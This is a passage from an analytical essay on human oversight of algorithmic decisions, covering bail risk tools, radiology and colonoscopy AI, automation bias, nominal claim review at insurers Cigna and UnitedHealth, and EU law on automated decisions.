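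The gains were smaller in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2025), a Stanford student project by Wang, Feinstein and Chen. It tested nine learning methods in a simple economy fitted to data from 1955 to 2025. The best had an average loss about 10% below that of the Taylor rule. That difference is only one to two standard errors, because results varied widely between simulated histories and each method was run 100 to 200 times. Never changing the interest rate was just 5% worse than following the Taylor rule, and one learned rule did worse than never changing the rate. Wang and colleagues say that such methods may not yet be ready to replace human judgement.

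They trained and tested their rules in the same fitted economy, and Brainard's example shows why this makes a rule look better than it is. Suppose that each unit of action in the simulated economy always lowers inflation by exactly 1 point. A program trained there will learn to act at full strength, because the simulation has no penalty for doing so. If the true effect has a variance of 0.25, the program's expected loss will be 25% higher than that of a bank that acts at 80% strength. Training in many simulated economies with different effects would teach the program to act less strongly, but only in response to the kinds of uncertainty its designers had included. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, likewise concludes that the method's successes depend on accurate simulators, and he warns that a program can settle on a poor policy with no sign that anything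 is wrong.

### Why officials keep the decision

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, gives reasons for caution in his December 2025 speech *AI and the future of central banking*. He says the Bundesbank uses machine learning to model inflation and interest rates, among other things, but has found that it is not always better than traditional methods. He sees it as an additional tool for staff that does not replace expert knowledge. He also says that central banks depend on transparency and credibility, which are harder to maintain with a model whose workings people cannot follow.

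Better models could weaken the argument from accuracy, but transparency would still matter because a central bank influences the economy partly through what people expect it to do. A bank can explain the Taylor rule in a sentence, and people can use it to anticipate the next decision. Explaining why a neural network had recommended an interest rate of 3.5% would be much harder. Nagel does not treat this obstacle as permanent and proposes investing in methods that make such models easier to explain.

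Someone also has to decide what the rule should aim for, as with Kentucky's release threshold. Wang and colleagues gave missing the inflation target a weight of 1, missing the unemployment target 0.5 and changing the interest rate 0.1, and they admit these weights are somewhat arbitrary. The treaties make price stability the ECB's main objective, but they do not specify how much unemployment is acceptable to return inflation to target a year sooner.

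Slow feedback makes any rule hard to test in practice. In estimates Ciccarelli presents, a change in interest rates has its largest effect on unemployment after 12 months and on inflation after 25. Ten years therefore contain fewer than five separate 25-month periods in which to see how a rule has affected inflation. Committees learn from the same slow feedback, so the difficulty of testing rules is not evidence that committees decide better than rules do.

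A more modest step is to let a formal model recommend a path for interest rates while the committee decides whether to follow it. *A primer on optimal policy projections*, by Dengler, Gerke and colleagues at the Bundesbank, describes one approach, which uses a model to derive recommendations for different scenarios. Flak similarly imagines a trained artificial central bank as one input among several. Before voting, a committee could compare such a recommendation with the Taylor rule and with its own preferred rate. Recording all three each time would build up evidence of how they differ, although the committee would only observe the results of the rate it chose.

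## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A committee that records when it overrides a model's recommendation can later check whether the overrides improved its decisions. Whether they did depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the committee.

Suppose a reviewer sees every decision, catches 40% of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs. If the model errs in 2% of cases, it makes 20 errors per 1,000 decisions. The reviewer fixes 8 of them and creates about 29 new ones, so the error rate after review rises to about 4.1%. If the model errs in 15% of cases, the same reviewer fixes 60 errors per 1,000 decisions and creates about 26, so the error rate after review falls to about 11.6%.

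With a model error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a rate of wrong overturns *f*, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors when *e* is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 3/43, or about 7%. The same reviewer therefore adds about 21 errors per 1,000 cases in normal times and removes about 35 per 1,000 once the model has degraded. Keeping review on all the time reduces errors overall only if the model is degraded more than 38% of the time.

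These calculations weight all errors equally. If catching an error does five times as much good as a wrong overturn does harm, the break-even point falls to about 1.5%, and review is worthwhile even with the good model.

The share of overrides that turn out to be right is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill because it also depends on the quality of the model. In this example, equally skilled reviewers are right in 21% of their overrides with the good model and 70% with the bad one. An institution needs to estimate *c* and *f* separately, which is difficult when it sees outcomes only for cases decided one way.

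### Two bail studies with opposite results

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

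A judge may override a tool just because she wants to jail more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate that preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. They estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released from the trend across stricter and more lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues had done for New York.

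In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates, with a standard error of 0.5. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same two shares.

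They also report that most judges' overrides were no better than random, but that result is less certain. Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and 15.9% of those, or 132 people, committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 147 would have committed misconduct if all 1,000 had been released. That leaves 15 among the 170 whom judges detained, a rate of 9%, so the detained group would have been safer than the released one. But the estimate of 147 has a standard error of 10. If the true number were two standard errors higher, at 167, the rate among detained defendants would be about 21%, and the judges would have done better than chance.

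The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favoured the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half, the judge saw scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky now uses.

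Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the score partly solves the selective labels problem, because both groups contain about the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released on a signature. Suppose the judge releases 600 such people per 1,000 cases without the score and 590 with it. Then about ten more people per 1,000 cases received unnecessary cash bail when the judge had the score. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of such people.

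Seeing the tool's recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions but did not significantly change the share of decisions that were wrong. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it, according to counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The tool never decided cases by itself in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had in cases where it would have released someone and the judge set bail. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same inputs and found it too harsh in the same way. The analysis covers only about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

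| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Developed and tested on local defendants | Public Safety Assessment, with a formula that turns scores into a recommendation |
| Share the tool would detain or bail | 16% | About 36% |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature release or cash bail |
| Outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Judges | 62, all of whom saw the score | The same judge with and without the score |
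| How the algorithm was tested | At each judge's own release rate | At the tool's own recommendation |

The last row of the table probably explains much of the disagreement. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, a difference of roughly 110 people per 1,000 cases. To avoid more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, the tool would have had to recommend bail for at least 110 more people who would be arrested again, and only about 250 per 1,000 were arrested again. The tool recommended bail more often largely because of where somebody set the cut-off. The trial does not show whether the tool would have chosen better than the judge if it had recommended bail only as often as the judge imposed it.

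The finding against the tool also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge did better overall only when they counted one unnecessary cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the result was ambiguous.

Differences between the courts may matter too. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes, took place by video, and almost never included the prosecutor. Judges who learn so little beyond the file have few chances to improve on a score. The Dane County judge may also have been a good one, and a study of one judge with and without a tool cannot show how much judges differ.

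All the mid-Atlantic judges saw the score, so that study does not show whether it improved their decisions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results. They find that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help.

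### What useful overrides are based on

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between relevant facts unavailable to a tool, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as a judge's fatigue. An override based on either looks like discretion to an observer. Angelova and colleagues tried to tell them apart by dividing the mid-Atlantic judges into a weaker and a stronger group. The misconduct rate among defendants released by the weaker group was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, while the stronger group's rate was 1.5 points lower.

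The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and treated recorded facts in much the same way. Both groups were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as in the studies Dawes collected, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests they knew something useful that was not among the tool's inputs.

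The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. They also set money bail 9.9 points more often, although the report had no information about what a defendant could afford. The stronger judges more often imposed conditions such as supervision or addiction treatment.

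Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges. Sometimes a judge handled the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually ordered the earlier release. Even so, the weaker judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

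This evidence is only suggestive. The cutoff for the stronger group is lenient, since it includes any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. The better judges may also have differed from the others in ways that neither the reports nor a survey of the judges captured. But the pattern fits the broken-leg argument. Some judges found facts that justified overriding the score, while many more treated weak clues as decisive.

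### Recommendations that shift the blame

Judges also respond to how an override could affect them personally. Writing about Kentucky's 2011 release default, Albright argued that a recommendation can take some of the blame for a bad outcome off the judge. To check that the default did more than inform judges about risk, she looked at defendants who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. These defendants were clearly low-risk even without a score, so the legal requirement to consider it would have told judges little. The share of decisions not to set money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

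Blame can affect whether a judge overrides a recommendation. Suppose a judge gives detaining someone a weight of 15 and the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 100. She will release anyone whose risk is below 15%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame by a quarter, her cut-off rises to 20%. If a recommendation to detain increases the blame by half, her cut-off falls to 10%. She would then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 12%, even though she would have released him without the recommendation.

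A judge may therefore not use her private information even when it is good. A low override rate might mean that judges agree with the tool or that they are afraid to disagree with it, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The mid-Atlantic data show a similar response. Release rates fell by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, though the displayed risk score also rose a step there.

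Albright cites Hausman's related finding that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after it removed recommendations to release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so that case can't separate the effect of blame from the effect of information.

### How doctors weigh an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image.

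Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of a disease before anyone looks at the scan, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading alone would multiply the odds by 6, and the AI's prediction alone would multiply them by 9. If the AI's prediction already reflects everything the radiologist saw, the correct odds are the AI's, 9 to 9, or 50%. A radiologist who discounts the AI's factor from 9 to 3, but treats it as independent of their own reading, multiplies the odds by 6 × 3 = 18 and arrives at 67%.

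If the AI's result instead divides the odds by 9, the correct risk estimate is about 1%. The radiologist multiplies by 6, divides by 3 and gets 18%. She is too confident when the AI's result matches her reading, and she gives her own reading too much weight when they differ. If doctors order a biopsy whenever the estimated risk is above 15%, the second patient gets an unnecessary one.

These mistakes explain why the experiment favoured giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. That result depends on radiologists continuing to make the mistakes. Radiologists still have a clear role, because contextual information improved their performance, and an AI working from the image alone lacks that information.

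### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the opening example, automation bias lowers the reviewer's catch rate, because someone who accepts outputs without checking them misses more errors. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it is more accurate than the alternative, raises the rate of wrong overturns. The table uses invented rates to compare the original reviewer with a trusting one and a distrustful one.

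| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Total error if model errs in 2% | Total error if model errs in 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 3% | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Trusting | 10% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Distrustful | 60% | 12% | 12.6% | 16.2% |

The reviewer who trusts the model does little harm while it works well, but also helps little after it fails. The distrustful reviewer catches the most errors, but their overrides add more errors than they remove, both before and after the model fails. An institution that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would wrongly rank the distrustful reviewer first.

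In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% with right suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

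Rare errors are also harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who catches 40% of a model's errors when it fails often might catch a smaller share when it fails rarely. If the model erred in 2% of cases and the reviewer wrongly overrode 3% of its correct decisions, a drop in the catch rate from 40% to 20% would raise total error after review from 4.1% to 4.5%.

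People tend to become averse to using a model after they see it make mistakes. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants could tie a bonus to a model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. People without that experience may favor the model. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. National-security professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

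People are most likely to reject a model's good advice (algorithm aversion) when they have opinions of their own and the model's errors are easy to see. They are more likely to accept its bad advice (automation bias) when errors are rare, checking takes effort and the output arrives before they have formed a view. Bail judges who hear about a serious crime by someone on release are in the first situation, while a clerk who approves hundreds of routine claims a day is closer to the second. People may also move from one to the other, ignoring a tool after a notorious mistake and then approving its outputs by habit once it has worked for a few years.

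People who trust the model more will usually overturn fewer of its correct outputs and also catch fewer of its errors. Asking them to trust it more or less is therefore not an obvious fix for either problem. To improve both rates together, they need better information about which outputs are wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments for a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

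Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate. One explanation is that people who are better at the task than the model are also better at judging when it is wrong. Patrick Hemmer and colleagues had earlier found that AI-assisted people performed best in only 16 of 53 articles.

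Comparing a combination with the better of its two members is a demanding test, and chance biases it slightly against the combination. Suppose a person, an AI and their combination are all 70% accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores will average about 71.7%, so the combination will look 1.7 points worse on average despite being just as accurate. This bias could explain some of the average loss, but not the difference between tasks where people were better and tasks where the AI was.

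The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved large language models, and none involved current ones. The later Wikipedia fact-checking experiment fits the pattern for decision tasks, since people who saw GPT-4o's probabilities did slightly worse than the model alone. The Swedish mammography trial does not establish whether human overrides improve decisions, because the AI never decided alone.

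In a July 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and Eric Topol argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Separate roles would reduce both problems in the cases that people no longer review, but would also lose whatever private information people would have brought to those cases.

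### Skill after routine use of AI

A person who relies on AI every day may become less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), using data from four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they did some examinations with it and some without.

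The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

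But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison centres that continued without AI over the same months, so something else may have caused it. Workload also increased, with the number of colonoscopies in the study rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 done with AI. Doctors under more time pressure might have missed more growths even without ever using the AI.

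When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is higher than without AI in the same period but lower than the 28.4% before its introduction. Since such systems usually raise detection, later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or conditions may have become worse. But a difference of 3 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for recorded patient characteristics helps only if those characteristics capture whatever changed.

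If the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like, but long enough to get used to waiting for a mark on the screen. The difference matters for any fallback that depends on people, because attention might return within days of switching off the model, while lost skill would require retraining. A stronger test would introduce AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates, keep workloads similar, and measure the same doctors again after a period without it.

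If a modest loss of skill lowered a reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 32%, the total error rate with a badly degraded model would rise from 11.6% to 12.8%. Review would reduce errors only if the model's error rate were above about 8.6%, rather than 7%. An institution that counts on its staff to take over when a model fails should therefore test them periodically without the model.

### Who should hold discretion, and on what record

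If judges differ as much as the mid-Atlantic data suggest, a single rule would not suit all of them. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would lose the stronger judges' knowledge, and letting every judge override it freely would keep the weaker judges' mistakes. The natural answer is to give more discretion to judges whose overrides have improved decisions.

A judge's track record predicts her later performance better than her credentials do. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relation between a judge's performance and her years of experience, whether she had a law degree, or how often she overrode the tool. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested and could have arisen by chance. On average, a judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases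 did 0.69 points worse in the second half.

Building the record takes a long time, though. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases over nearly three and a half years and released about 510 defendants. With misconduct near 16%, the standard error on one judge's rate is about 1.6 points, even if the algorithm's rate is known exactly. The stronger group's average advantage was 1.5 points. A judge would need about 2,900 cases, or 16 years at the average caseload, for an advantage of that size to be twice its standard error.

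People who override badly are easier to identify than those who override well. With 610 cases, the weaker group's average disadvantage of 3.5 points is more than twice the standard error. An institution could therefore limit the discretion of people with clearly bad records long before it could prove that anyone deserves more discretion. It should still be careful, because if 62 judges were all exactly as good as the algorithm, one or two would look that much worse by chance.

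Pooling overrides across judges by reason would show sooner whether they improve decisions. If 62 judges each override a score 40 times because a defendant has arranged addiction treatment, the resulting 2,480 overrides are enough to learn whether that reason is a good one. The institution could then allow overrides for reasons that have proved useful and require more support for others. This works only if judges record their reasons before they know the outcome, and it can't assess reasons so rare that there will never be enough cases to judge them.

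Discretion could also depend on the type of case. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied when to show the Dane County judge the tool's recommendation. The best rule in their data was to show it only for defendants with relatively high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. This rule reduced wrong decisions by only about one case in 100 compared with never showing the recommendation, so there was little to gain from choosing the cases more carefully.

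The record must cover overrides towards both release and detention, although only mistaken releases come to light on their own. In the mid-Atlantic city, people released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than people released in line with it. A court that evaluated judges only on these visible failures would teach them to override the recommendation only when the override leads to detention.

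Where the law allows courts to decide cases with or without human overrides, random assignment can measure how overrides affect unnecessary detention. A court could send a random half of borderline cases to a judge who may override the tool, and follow the tool's recommendation in the other half. Both halves would contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the difference in how many of those people are released would show how much unnecessary detention the overrides cause or prevent.

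## What a human reviewer needs in order to disagree with the model

Overrides can improve decisions only if reviewers are able to disagree with the model's outputs. Some reviewers approve outputs so fast that their review is nominal, meaning that a person signs each decision but the model's output determines it. The best-known accusations of nominal review come from American health insurance, where a doctor normally has to sign off on any refusal on medical grounds.

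### Seconds per claim at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of those Cigna would cover for that test or treatment. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Review can therefore become nominal even when the software is only a lookup table and not a learned model.

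At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive services, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. The patient may still get the bill, however. The timings come from a news organisation's reporting, not a court finding. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Cigna is contesting a lawsuit over PxDx, and the complaint alleges a pace of about one denial a second.

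If Cigna's list is right, the doctors' signatures add nothing. If it is wrong, a signature that takes a second won't correct it.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a learned model that compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of further care they will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

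In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that somebody appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. The company denies nearly every other substantive allegation.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made nH Predict the main factor in deciding how much care patients received and forced nurses and doctors to follow the estimate. UnitedHealth says that physicians made every adverse decision. Both accounts appear in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which the parties stipulated no facts.

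According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. Any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 medical directors, doctors with eight to twelve weeks of in-house training who review the patient's own clinical information. As described, this protects patients the way Kentucky's protocol protects defendants, because the harsher outcome always requires a senior person's agreement. The lawsuit is about whether the medical directors were free to disagree.

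In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, several of them because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The case may therefore end without a general ruling on how far an insurer can rely on a model.

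The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. She did not order it to hand over the source code. Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that she granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories.

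In *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to amend its answer to add the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment on September 1 (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class, and set a schedule under which the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Elkins has since asked both sides to propose new dates. The court has not certified a class or found that nH Predict decided anyone's care.

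The March order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff took over the reviews in the same month that the tool was introduced, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the new reviewers and their instructions.

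The other is a "90% error rate", the share of appealed denials that patients are said to have won. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so this is the selective labels problem again, with appeals in place of releases. Of 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 reversed, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal can succeed because of new documents, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since a sick person may give up on a good case.

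### Power, information and time

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier proposal by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. An auditor cannot observe motivation directly but can check what an institution gives its reviewers. Six things matter most, and a reviewer who lacks any one of them may be unable to use the others.

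A reviewer needs the power to overrule the model. To check whether reviewers have it, an auditor can trace what happened to every disagreement from the past three months. If supervisors reversed half of them, the reviewers were only giving advice. The auditor should also time how long it takes to accept an output and to reject one, since a system can allow disagreement and still make it time-consuming. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a ten-minute form, a reviewer who rejects 20 cases a day spends 200 minutes on forms.

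The reviewer also needs information beyond the score. If she sees only the score and a summary written by the same model, she can check whether they agree but not whether either is right. Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish between a reviewer who forms a judgement independently and one whose judgement partly consists of what the system has shown her. An auditor can test for independent judgement by giving reviewers pairs of files that have the same score but differ in one fact that ought to matter, such as whether a patient lives alone up two flights of stairs. If reviewers always decide both files the same way, they are either not seeing that fact or not using it.

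Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has

8 × 3,600 / 400 = 72 seconds

for each, with no breaks. If she also spends 200 minutes on forms for 20 rejections, the other 380 cases get 44 seconds each. If a careful review takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the institution needs more than eight people to review all 400. With only one, it could have her spend eight minutes on each of the 40 most doubtful cases. That would leave 27 seconds for each of the others, and it would be more honest to call those automated.

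Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an OpenAI model had graded, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to look for the model's typical mistakes or for borderline grades, and some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The workshops were meant to find out what overseers need, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. Concentrating on easy answers is probably the worst way to catch errors, since a model is least likely to misgrade those.

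An auditor should look at the distribution of review times, because an average of 72 seconds could come from a few long reviews and hundreds of two-second ones. Some cases are obvious enough for a short review, so a better test is to halve the caseload of a randomly chosen group of reviewers. If they then catch a larger share of errors than the other reviewers, the others did not have enough time.

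### Competence, penalties and feedback

A competent reviewer can recognise a wrong output when she has the time and the case file. An auditor can test this by giving reviewers cases with known answers, first without the model and then with a wrong recommendation attached. Reviewers who fail without the model need training in the work itself, while those who succeed without it but accept the wrong recommendation show automation bias. A test with 50 planted errors can identify a group of weak reviewers but can hardly rank individuals, because at a catch rate of 40% the standard error is 7 percentage points.

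Reviewers must also be able to disagree without being punished for it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Suppose a coordinator had 100 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days, and the target applied to their average stay. Suppose also that each patient's needs typically differed from the projection by about six days. Even if the projections were right on average, the average of 100 stays would typically differ from the projection by 6/√100 = 0.6 days, or 3%. A coordinator who ignored the algorithm and gave every patient exactly the care they needed would miss the 1% target about three times in four.

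This suggests a test that doesn't depend on anyone admitting to pressure. The auditor compares how closely decisions match the model's estimates with how closely they could match if reviewers were deciding on the merits. A closer match than that means reviewers are following the estimate. The auditor should also compare the pay, ratings and disciplinary records of reviewers who often disagree with the model with those of equally accurate colleagues who rarely do. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce largely this kind of record.

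Finally, reviewers need to find out what happened in the cases they decided, including those where they accepted the model's output. If they hear only about their overrides, they never learn what they missed. An organization can test this by picking 100 old decisions and checking how often the reviewer learned the outcome.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on what the assistant should have done differently. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them, so the comments changed the assistant's behaviour only once, in the ninth week. The tutors called the work boring and repetitive, but their biggest complaint in the first workshop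 was that they could not tell whether it had any effect.

In that ninth week, Faas and colleagues also gave the tutors a new interface. It let them filter and save conversations, share them with one another, message students directly and receive comments on their own feedback. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. The tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between what overseers do and what the system does next.

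The study had no comparison group and several changes came in together, so it can't show which one helped. The stakes were also low, and the study didn't measure errors caught. Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations, which may have kept them attentive but also meant nobody looked at a representative sample. An institution that offers such a filter should also assign some cases at random.

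As with the bail judges, the override rate can't replace these tests. If a model errs in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer has the same override rate as someone who overrides 2% of cases at random.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, Article 22 still applies if the human involvement is only token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

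In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. If the court had agreed, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by saying that it had decided nothing, while the bank could not have explained the score. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if a clerk at the bank makes the final decision but turns down nearly everyone with a low score.

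The ruling doesn't define how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank refuses 97% of applicants below a cut-off, the clerks may be simply following the score, or they may have read each file and agreed with an accurate score. The paired-file test would help to tell these apart.

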